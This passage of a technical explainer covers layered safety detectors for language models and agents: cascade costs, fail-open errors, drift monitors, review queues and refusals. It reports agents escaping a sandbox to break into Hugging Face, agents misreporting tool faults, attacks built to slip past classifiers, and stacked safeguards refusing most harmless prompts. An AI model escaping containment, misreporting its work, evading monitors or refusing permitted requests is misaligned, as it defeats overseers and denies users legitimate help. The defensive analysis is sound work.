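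More prompts reached the last step when attacks came from unfamiliar sources, with GuardChain sending 20.3% of them to Mamba. Majhi and colleagues estimate the cost there at $3.58 per million prompts, but they charge each prompt only for the step that decided it. The prompts sent to Mamba had already gone through LightGBM, so the cascade formula charges them for both steps and gives 2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80 ≈ $4.15. Running Mamba on every prompt would therefore cost 1.6 times as much as GuardChain, not 1.9 times.

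GuardChain missed most of the unfamiliar attacks, even though it escalated a fifth of prompts. Without Mamba, the first two steps let through 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks (72.2%). Majhi and colleagues say that LightGBM was confident about all 2,307, so none fell within the 0.15 margin. But they also say that Mamba recovered 397 of them, which it could do only if GuardChain had escalated those 397. LightGBM can therefore have confidently passed at most 1,910, about 60% of all the attacks. Adding Mamba as the last step raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573, but Mamba alone scored 0.981.

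A wider margin helps only with errors where the earlier detector's score is close to the threshold. Widening it from 0.05 to 0.15 raised F1 on the unfamiliar attacks from 0.478 to 0.573, but changed F1 by no more than 0.002 on the other two sets of prompts. LightGBM had learned which words appear in known jailbreaks, so it could score an attack in new words as clearly safe. An operator who expects new kinds of attack needs a first step that detects them, or a way to send on prompts that the first step classifies as safe.

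### A first step that recognises the topic

The first step can check the content's topic instead of looking for attacks. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI cascade in which a fast classifier checks whether content is about biology, and a second classifier that needs more compute runs only on the content that is.

Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harmful intent, and a new style of jailbreak may still be obviously about biology. The drawback is that every harmless question on the topic also goes to the second step. If 2% of a general assistant's traffic is about biology, this costs little. In a product for biology laboratories, it might be nearly all the traffic. A cascade is cheaper than running its second detector on everything only if

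c₁ < (1 − e) · c₂

If the first step costs a third as much as the second, the cascade stops saving money once it escalates two thirds of the traffic. Attackers can also disguise the topic, and a filter that can't interpret the disguise will let the exchange through.

DoorDash, a delivery company, uses cheap first steps for a different reason: many messages on its platform are easy to classify. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how the company replaced a costly system that used only language models. Fast internal models now filter the obvious cases, and a language model scores the more ambiguous ones on several scales.

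### OpenAI's four steps for monitoring agents

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer cascade that monitors the company's own agents for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests. OpenAI calls each step a layer and numbers the layers from 0. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how each layer works.

| Step | Detector | What it can use |
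|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Activation probes | The agent's internal states |
| Layer 1 | An LLM judge | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| Layer 2 | Investigating agents | Transcripts from the agent's earlier work, and code they can run in an isolated environment |
| Layer 3, for sensitive work | Automated investigation | Network logs, other system records and past incidents |

Each step has more information than the one before it, whereas both classifiers in Anthropic's first cascade read the same exchange. The extra information can settle cases that a transcript leaves open. For example, if an agent's transcript contains a suspicious command, network logs can show whether the command reached an outside server.

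To address confident misses, OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag to the next step. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour. The sample also provides an estimate of how many cases the first step misses, since each miss found in it represents about 20 in total.

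When harm is rare, sampling adds a lot of work and finds few misses. In the running example, the first step passes about 950,000 exchanges a day, two or three of them harmful. A 5% sample adds 47,500 exchanges to the 50,000 that the first step already escalates, which nearly doubles the second step's work. The sample would include a harmful exchange about once every eight days. Because the two detectors tend to miss the same cases, the second step would flag only a little over half of these harmful exchanges. The estimate of the first step's misses would therefore be too low unless a more accurate reviewer also checked the sample.

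Some of the riskiest activity skips the probes. Reinforcement-learning runs on OpenAI's most advanced models and internal traffic from Codex, its coding tool, go straight to the LLM judge. The judge checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its input. The probes can't cause a miss in these workloads, but the judge has to run on everything, so e is 1.

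This cascade mostly reviews actions after they have happened. High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training staff within 15 minutes, which is too slow to stop a single email but may be fast enough to interrupt a long attack. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically. OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

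Diario TI notes that no one has published an independent validation of this replay. It also reports that OpenAI's monitors for such behaviour had not been running on those tests, so the original failure was a lack of coverage. A live case from September is better evidence. A model in a training run reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

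The version for outside customers does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers, according to NDTV Profit. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The last step of the cascade may then be a user with less time or expertise than OpenAI's staff, and the user's miss rate counts towards *a*, just as an automated detector's would.

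### When some components rewrite the text

The order of detectors that only read a message affects cost and delay, but not each detector's verdict. Once a component changes the message, every later component works on the changed version, so the order also affects the verdicts.

Text should be put into a standard form before the detectors check it. Suppose an agent places invisible characters between the digits of a card number. A pattern for 16 consecutive digits won't match, although a person would see an ordinary card number. If another component removes those characters first, the pattern matches. In Metere's system for outgoing messages, this step removes only features with no legitimate use, so the operator can apply it to every message from the first day. The riskier rewriting and statistical checks run in an audit mode until their normal behaviour is known.

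A detector that measures a message should run before any step that removes information from it. Base64, a common way to write binary data as text, can carry up to six bits per character, so a block of 200 characters could hide up to 1,200 bits. If a language model rephrased the message first, it might remove the block before Metere's detector could count those bits against the destination's allowance. The rephrased message would be safe, but the allowance would not be reduced and the operator would have no record of the attempt.

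Masking personal data causes a similar problem. Cloudera's sequence masks it before the LLM judge runs, so a judge that needs to compare two bank account numbers may find only two masks. This order may still be right if another company runs the judge and should not receive the numbers. The operator could then have a rule compare the numbers before they are masked and pass only the result to the judge.

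Detectors that run before a message is rewritten can't catch problems the rewrite introduces. Metere limits this risk by fixing the rephrasing model's instructions in the program and marking the message as data, so that text inside it is less likely to act as a command. A further check after the rewrite would be safer where a changed word could do harm, such as the amount in a payment instruction. It is better not to rewrite exact values like these at all.

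The system also needs a rule for combining different responses. In Metere's design, rewrites build on one another, so if one component masks a card number and the next removes odd spacing, the message goes out with both changes. Delays add up, so a two-second delay and a three-second delay hold the message for five seconds. If a component blocks the message, the remaining components do not run and cannot release it.

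If the last verdict decided the outcome, rather than any block being final, an attacker would only have to get past the last component. Final blocks are compatible with a cascade if the first step's flag only escalates the request to the second step, which confirms or dismisses the flag. An operator who wants later detectors to correct an earlier one's false alarms should let the earlier one escalate but not block.

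## What goes wrong when many checks share one point?

Detectors at one stage can miss the same cases. They also usually run inside the same software, send doubtful cases to the same reviewers and sometimes depend on the same outside company. A fault in any of these can disable several detectors or distort their results at once, often without a noticeable error message.

### When a detector gives no verdict

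A detector can time out, crash or lose its connection to the model it uses, which leaves the software around it without a verdict on the request. The check fails open if the software lets the request through, and fails closed if the software blocks it.

TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* is the manual for a gateway that relays requests between applications and models. The gateway offers three settings for each detector.

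| Setting | If the detector finds a violation | If the detector breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | Block | Block |
| Enforce But Ignore On Error | Block | Let through |
| Audit | Let through and log | Let through |

TrueFoundry advises operators to start with Audit, move to the middle setting once the results look right, and use Enforce where they need strict compliance. Under the middle setting, if a detector's provider has an outage, the application keeps running without the protection, and users see no difference.

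When a gateway fails closed, each added detector makes it block more harmless requests. If five detectors each fail to answer 0.1% of requests, at unrelated times, the gateway blocks about 5,000 of every million harmless requests because of errors alone. Detectors may also fail at the same time. TrueFoundry's built-in detectors for personal data and prompt injection both run on Microsoft Azure services, so a wider Azure fault could stop both.

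Whether to block requests or let them through depends on how likely a request is to be harmful when the detector has failed. By the earlier rule, blocking is right if that chance is above R / (R + H), where R is the cost of a wrongful refusal and H is the cost of a harmful task. In the agent deployment, R is $5 and H is $5,000, so the cut-off is about 0.1%. Only 0.05% of tasks are harmful, so during a short, random fault, letting 1,000 tasks through costs about $2,500, while blocking them costs about $5,000.

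That answer reverses if harmful tasks are more than twice as common as usual among the tasks that reach a broken detector. This could easily happen, because attackers may notice an outage or send inputs that are more likely to cause errors. In the chat assistant, harmful requests would have to be about ten times as common as usual before failing closed became the better choice.

An operator can also choose which actions to block when the check fails. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a check for robots controlled by language models. It rejects ordinary actions if the checker crashes, a required field is missing or the robot's information is out of date. A network fault can therefore stop the robot from working, so a separate policy permits a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a safe position or asking a human for help. Similarly, the invoice assistant could keep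 reading and drafting during an outage but hold its emails until the check is working again. The operator must then maintain a second policy and keep it short, because the actions it permits skip the main check.

### Errors that turn into approvals

A check set to fail closed can still let calls through if other code turns the failure into an approval first. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) found an example in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. An optional component has a model check each proposed tool call against a security policy. The model can approve the call, refuse it or refer it to the user. But the component also approves the call if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if it gets no reply. If a tool has no policy, the component checks the call against an empty one. Five of the component's six exits allow the call.

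Two later guards fail closed when a checker reports an error, but they never receive the error because the component has already replaced it with an ordinary approval. A developer who read only the code for the two guards would conclude that the system was safe.

The developer can fix this by approving a call only if the judge model explicitly allows it and returning an error for every other outcome. Badly formatted replies will then interrupt legitimate work, so the developer also has to make the judge's output more reliable or let the judge retry.

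Metere describes a related problem in the hook that handles an agent's outgoing messages. The hook discards errors from the components attached to it so that one faulty component can't hold up every message. As a result, if a detector tries to block a message by raising an error, the hook sends the message anyway.

In Metere's design, a detector cancels a message by returning an explicit instruction, and the program that runs the detectors also cancels the message if a detector set to enforce hits an unexpected error. A bug in one component can therefore stop all outgoing messages, which is the problem the hook was meant to avoid. Metere accepts this for most components but not for the language model that rephrases messages. If that model is unavailable, the message continues without rephrasing.

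An LLM judge can also fail by running out of tokens before it answers. Some models write hidden reasoning first, and operators may limit the number of tokens to save time and money. If the reasoning uses up the limit, the reply is empty, and the software may record a default score instead of an error.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) measured how often token limits kept older reasoning models from returning a valid score. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and two similar models returned no valid score on any of 100 prompts. At 46 tokens, o3 returned valid scores for half of the simple harmless prompts. It needed 117 tokens to reach the same rate for harmful prompts with an attack string attached.

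A developer who tested an 80-token limit only on harmless prompts would find that the judge usually worked, even though it would fail on most of the attacks. The two sets of prompts also differed in length and wording, so harmful content may not have caused the difference in failure rates. Whatever the cause, an operator should test the limit on attacks as well as ordinary requests and count an empty reply as a failure. A higher limit makes some verdicts slower and more expensive.

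One unrelated setting can turn off a whole group of detectors. TrueFoundry's gateway does not run its output detectors when an application streams its reply, showing users the text as the model writes it. These detectors need the complete reply, so a developer who turns on streaming to make a product feel faster turns them all off. Keeping them on means making users wait for the full reply, which adds about 12 seconds for the 600-token reply in the earlier example.

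The agent's own account is a poor way to find such faults. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested agents with tools that failed without an error message. In 56.6% of cases under neutral instructions, the agents reported that there was no data. They presented the fault as a safety refusal in only 0.25% of cases, but this rose to 3.95% when their instructions stressed safety. An operator who counted refusals from the agents' replies would record these mislabeled faults as evidence that the safety system worked. Each detector and tool should instead log whether it passed the request, blocked it or failed.

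### False refusals in the assembled stack

In the joint-miss tests, Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards offered little protection beyond the guard model's. They also made the system less useful to harmless users. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports how many of 100 harmless prompts, written as counterparts to the harmful requests, Vicuna failed to answer. The count includes blocks by a safeguard and refusals by the model.

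With no safeguard, Vicuna refused 8 of the 100. With one safeguard at a time, it refused between 8 and 39, and at least one of the seven safeguards led to a refusal on 60. With the full stack, it refused 83, more than the 60 an operator would expect from combining the results of the separate tests.

If the safeguards' false refusals were unrelated, their separate refusal rates would imply 81 rather than 60, so the safeguards tended to refuse the same harmless prompts. This overlap helps users, although detectors that miss the same attacks provide less protection. A detector that works differently from the others may catch more of the attacks they miss, but it may also interrupt more users they would have let through.

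The other 23 refusals came from interference, as no safeguard caused any of them when tested alone. Two of the seven safeguards change how the model answers, one by adding an instruction and the other by using altered copies of the prompt. With the extra instruction present, the model may refuse an altered copy that it would normally answer. The changed text can also affect the two activation probes, because they read the model's internal states.

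A second set of 400 harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. The separate tests implied a refusal rate of 90% on these, but the full stack refused 398 of the 400. Both sets are much harder than everyday traffic, and Vicuna alone refused 16% of the second, so an ordinary product would refuse less often. Still, the tests show that adding up separate false-refusal rates can underestimate the combined rate, even after allowing for overlap.

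Interference may also weaken protection. On Llama 2, the attacker succeeded on 50% of requests against the safeguard that uses altered copies, compared with 15% against the unprotected model, mostly because it found stronger prompts when working against the safeguard. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed gave both set-ups the same 100 prompts, the attack still succeeded on 53 with the safeguard and 42 without it. That gap could be due to chance. If it is real, the likely reason is that small changes to a prompt can stop Llama 2 from refusing, so most of the copies get a harmful answer.

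Operators can remedy both problems by testing the assembled stack on harmless and harmful prompts, and repeating the test whenever a component changes. They can also set an overall limit on false refusals and divide it among the detectors, but this makes each detector miss more harmful requests. If five detectors share a limit of 0.1% equally and their false alarms do not overlap, each can flag only 0.02% of harmless requests. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a detector that missed 10% of harmful requests when it could flag 0.1% of harmless ones would miss about 20% when it could flag only 0.02%.

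### One threshold for several kinds of traffic

Developers often set a threshold using a collection of harmless text, for instance at the score that only 1% of it exceeds. The same threshold can flag a very different share of another kind of text. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their thresholds to block 1% of 805 general instructions. With these thresholds, the probe on the model's middle layer blocked 26% of the 100 harmless counterparts to harmful requests and 15% of the OR-Bench prompts.

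Their other probe, on an early layer, had mostly learned to recognise the source of the text. Its scores distinguished between prompts from two harmless collections about 87% of the time, but when given a harmful and a harmless prompt from the same benchmark, it ranked the harmful one higher only 64% of the time. A detector like this could flag harmless text from a new product just because the style is different.

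A shared gateway makes this hard to notice, because it may carry traffic from many products. Suppose it blocks 0.1% of ordinary chat but 10% of requests from a security team whose tool accounts for 1% of the traffic. The overall block rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.2%

An operator who looked only at this figure would see a small increase, while the security team would find its tool almost unusable.

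Setting a separate threshold for each product solves the problem if there is enough traffic to measure each product's false-positive rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 requests will contain about ten false alarms, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 requests, the range narrows to between 0.08% and 0.12%. A small product may need months to collect that many requests.

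### Escalations that nobody reviews

Sending a case to a human stops nothing unless someone reviews it in time or the system holds the action until then. The scoring rule for these cases reversed five of Yang's conclusions about checks on tool calls, mainly because one judge, GPT-5.5, escalated far more dangerous actions than the others. Counting those as caught lowered its miss rate from 9.8% to 1.4%, as noted earlier, and had four other effects:

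- Its misses appeared to have an unusually low correlation with those of the other judges.
- Adding it to the other three judges appeared to catch 21 more actions, of which it had actually blocked only 13.
- Combining judges from different companies appeared to have about twice the advantage.
- The advantage of pairing rules with a judge, instead of using two judges, was clear in only six of 12 comparisons on one collection. It was clear in all 12 if escalations counted as misses.

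Every reversal made GPT-5.5 look better, although all it had done was ask for help more often. Yang had no data on human reviewers and so could not say which scoring rule was correct. An operator can measure what happens to escalated cases. If a detector lets through a share a of harmful cases outright, escalates a share e, and reviewers handle a share r of the escalations correctly and in time, the effective miss rate is

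a + e(1 − r)

when unreviewed actions go ahead. For GPT-5.5, this is 1.4% + 8.4% × (1 − r).

Sharing one review queue lowers r. Two people who each work eight hours a day and spend five minutes on each case can review 192 cases a day, which is enough for one detector that escalates 150. If three detectors each escalate 150, the reviewers reach only 43% of the cases, and GPT-5.5's effective miss rate rises to about 6.2%, even if the reviewers never make a mistake. Each detector's developer may have tested it alone and assumed that the reviewers had time for all its escalations.

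The system also needs a rule for cases that no reviewer reaches in time. If it blocks the action, it prevents any harm but also refuses legitimate requests that were flagged by mistake. If it lets the action go ahead, the escalation has served no purpose. Operators who can't afford enough reviewers may do better to escalate fewer cases, giving priority to actions that can't be reversed.

### A judge that changes without notice

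An application that uses another company's model requests it by name, but a different model may respond. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of them. Twelve of these switches followed a refusal, and two others left a trace in the session record. For the other 36, the only sign was the field in each call's log that identifies the model used.

The older version of the judge handled 79% of the dangerous actions in the collection about cloud systems but only 32% in the collection used to tune the rule layer. Comparing the judge's results on those two collections would therefore partly have compared two models. Yang had planned to keep only the batches served by the more common version, but that would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so Yang used all the batches and also reported the two versions separately.

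Some model names refer to whichever version the company currently offers. When Yang requested "deepseek-chat", a model called DeepSeek V4 Flash answered all 1,638 calls. It missed about the same share of dangerous actions as in earlier DeepSeek verdicts, whose version nobody had recorded, but its false alarm rate was 3.3%, down from 8.5%. Users would welcome fewer false alarms, but an operator who had set other thresholds to allow for the old rate would be relying on an outdated figure. The prompts for the two sets of verdicts also differed slightly, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference.

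Requesting a specific dated version of the model reduces this risk, but the operator misses improvements until they test and adopt a newer one. Verdicts also depend on how the model is used. Two sets of verdicts recorded as coming from Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 76 and six false alarms on the same 379 harmless actions, because Yang collected them under different conditions. When Yang had judges assess actions one at a time instead of in batches, about one in ten verdicts changed. So the prompt and the way the software groups requests need version numbers too.

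Changing the main model can also affect a detector that nobody touched. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, the detectors that read only the prompt blocked the same share of attacks on Vicuna and Llama 2. The share blocked by the probes differed between the two models, even after retraining for the new model, because the internal states and the successful attacks had both changed. After upgrading the main model, an operator has to retrain and retest its probes, then check any rule that combines their scores with other detectors' scores.

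### Drift in the traffic

The traffic can change even if no component does. This is called drift, and it can make a detector less accurate without raising an error. Operators usually find out only after people have labelled enough recent cases, which can take weeks.

Leong tested a monitor that looks for changes in a detector's scores, which are available immediately. It keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and compares them with scores from an earlier period. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of scores at or below x. The monitor calculates the largest gap between the two periods:

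D = max |F_recent(x) − F_earlier(x)|

If 95% of the earlier scores were at or below 0.5 but only 70% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.25. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of unchanged traffic, recorded the largest D in each, and took a value near the top of that list.

The main test had 800 runs, covering four classifiers and five kinds of new text. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of the new kind. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a comparison stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, it detected the change after about 40 new prompts on average. The other runs failed because of false alarms, not missed changes.

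This was an easy test, since the new prompts were mostly harmful and completely replaced the harmless ones. In a simulation where the new prompts were only part of the traffic, the monitor detected them reliably only once they made up 20% of it. A method that adds up small deviations over time detected them at 4%, after about 930 prompts. Leong ran that simulation at a tenth to a fifth of its planned size.

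Either method would be too coarse to detect a new style of attack in most products. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, only about 1% of 100-score windows contain a harmful exchange. Even if all attackers switched to a method that the detector misses, D would hardly change. These monitors are more useful for noticing changes in harmless traffic, which affect the false-positive rate.

Attacks that fool the detector are especially hard to notice from its own scores. When Leong used 22 attacks designed to make one classifier give low scores, the monitor on that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. A second detector at the same stage can help. Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 attacks that the first classifier had scored as safe, so a large disagreement between the two could trigger an alarm. But when an attacker with full access to two related classifiers targeted both, 11 of 20 prompts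 got low scores from both.

Mixed traffic also causes false alarms. The monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless stream combined general chat with code, creative writing and longer conversations. A gateway shared by several products would carry this kind of mixture. Operators can calibrate the monitor on their real mixture or run a separate monitor for each product. Separate monitors take longer to fill their windows, and the operator has more thresholds to maintain.

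### What a refusal gives away

A block stops an action but also gives the agent, and anyone influencing it, some information. In Chinaei's earlier example, a refusal revealed that a protected file existed. Chinaei also notes that while one refusal may reveal little, a series of permitted and refused requests can reveal which resources exist and how the operator protects them. The agent can then pass on what it has inferred in a message that contains no protected data, so a detector that searches for such data will find nothing.

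With several detectors at one point, a detailed refusal can also reveal which one triggered the block. The simplest remedy is to give the agent the same short message for every block and keep the full reason in a log that only the operator can read. But a uniform message makes honest mistakes harder to correct. The checks in *Guardian Agent Bench* recovered about a fifth of failures, partly because their messages identified what was wrong with a call, such as a missing argument. An operator might use specific messages for formatting errors and a uniform one for anything related to security.

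Even if every refusal uses the same wording, the agent can still tell that its call was refused. Chinaei's monitor therefore records each refused call and marks the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. A rule can then stop that next call if it would send information outside the company. The monitor cannot detect whether the refusal affected the agent's decision, so it will sometimes stop a harmless email just because it came after a refused call.

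### Tests that find these failures

A shadow deployment, or Audit mode in TrueFoundry's gateway, is the best way to measure false alarms on an operator's own traffic. It should record each detector's verdict as well as the combined result, and break the results down by product. Because an audit lets errors through, the operator has to count them separately from passes. Otherwise, a detector that never runs will look like one that never raises a false alarm.

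An ordinary shadow deployment can't find all the effects of components that rewrite text or change the model's answers, because these components only record what they would have done and later detectors still receive the original version. To find the interference that caused 23 extra refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, an operator has to run copies of requests through a fully active system and discard the replies. Each copy takes an extra model run, so operators will usually have to test only a sample of requests. If the system is an agent, the operator also needs to simulate its tools, or the test may send real emails.

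Removing one detector at a time measures what each contributes to the complete stack. The results from Vicuna show how useful this can be.

| Safeguards | Attack success | Refusals on 100 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8 |
| All seven | 2% | 83 |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 82 |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26 |

Removing the guard model raises attack success by 55 percentage points and lets through only one more harmless prompt, while removing the other six raises attack success by one point and lets through 57 more harmless prompts. The table covers only the first attack method, and the guard model missed 19% of attacks under the second, so the other six may be more useful than the table suggests. An operator should repeat the comparison with several kinds of attack before removing anything.

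Testing the removal of each detector separately can also mislead if two detectors catch the same attacks. Each will look unnecessary because the other still catches them, but removing both would let those attacks through. The operator should remove one and rerun the test before considering another.

A forced-error drill tests for the faults described above. The operator deliberately breaks each component in a test copy of the system and sends a request that the check should block.

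| Fault to create | Result that reveals a problem |
|---|---|
| The detector times out | A request passes although the setting is Enforce |
| The detector raises an error | The surrounding software discards it and continues |
| The judge's reply is empty or cut short | The log contains an ordinary score or approval |
| The judge's reply has the wrong format | The tool call runs |
| A tool has no policy | The judge approves calls to it by default |
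| The application streams its reply | The output detectors leave no record |
| No reviewer responds | The action runs when the waiting time ends |

Drills in a test copy reveal little about faults that begin later in the live system. To catch those, the operator can regularly send each interface a harmless test message that every working detector must flag. If they send one every minute, they will notice within about a minute when a detector stops working. The test messages should use the same settings as customers, including streaming, and have no real effect if a check lets them through.

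The log for every detector should include the model version requested and the version served, the prompt version, the score, the verdict or error, and the time taken. For an escalation, it should also include who reviewed the case, when, and what they decided. When a version changes, the operator can rerun a fixed collection of harmful and harmless cases. A few dozen harmless cases would usually be enough to notice a jump like the one from six to 76 false alarms in 379, but detecting a change from 8.5% to 3.3% takes several hundred. None of these fields has to contain the user's text, so the operator can keep them for much longer than the conversations.
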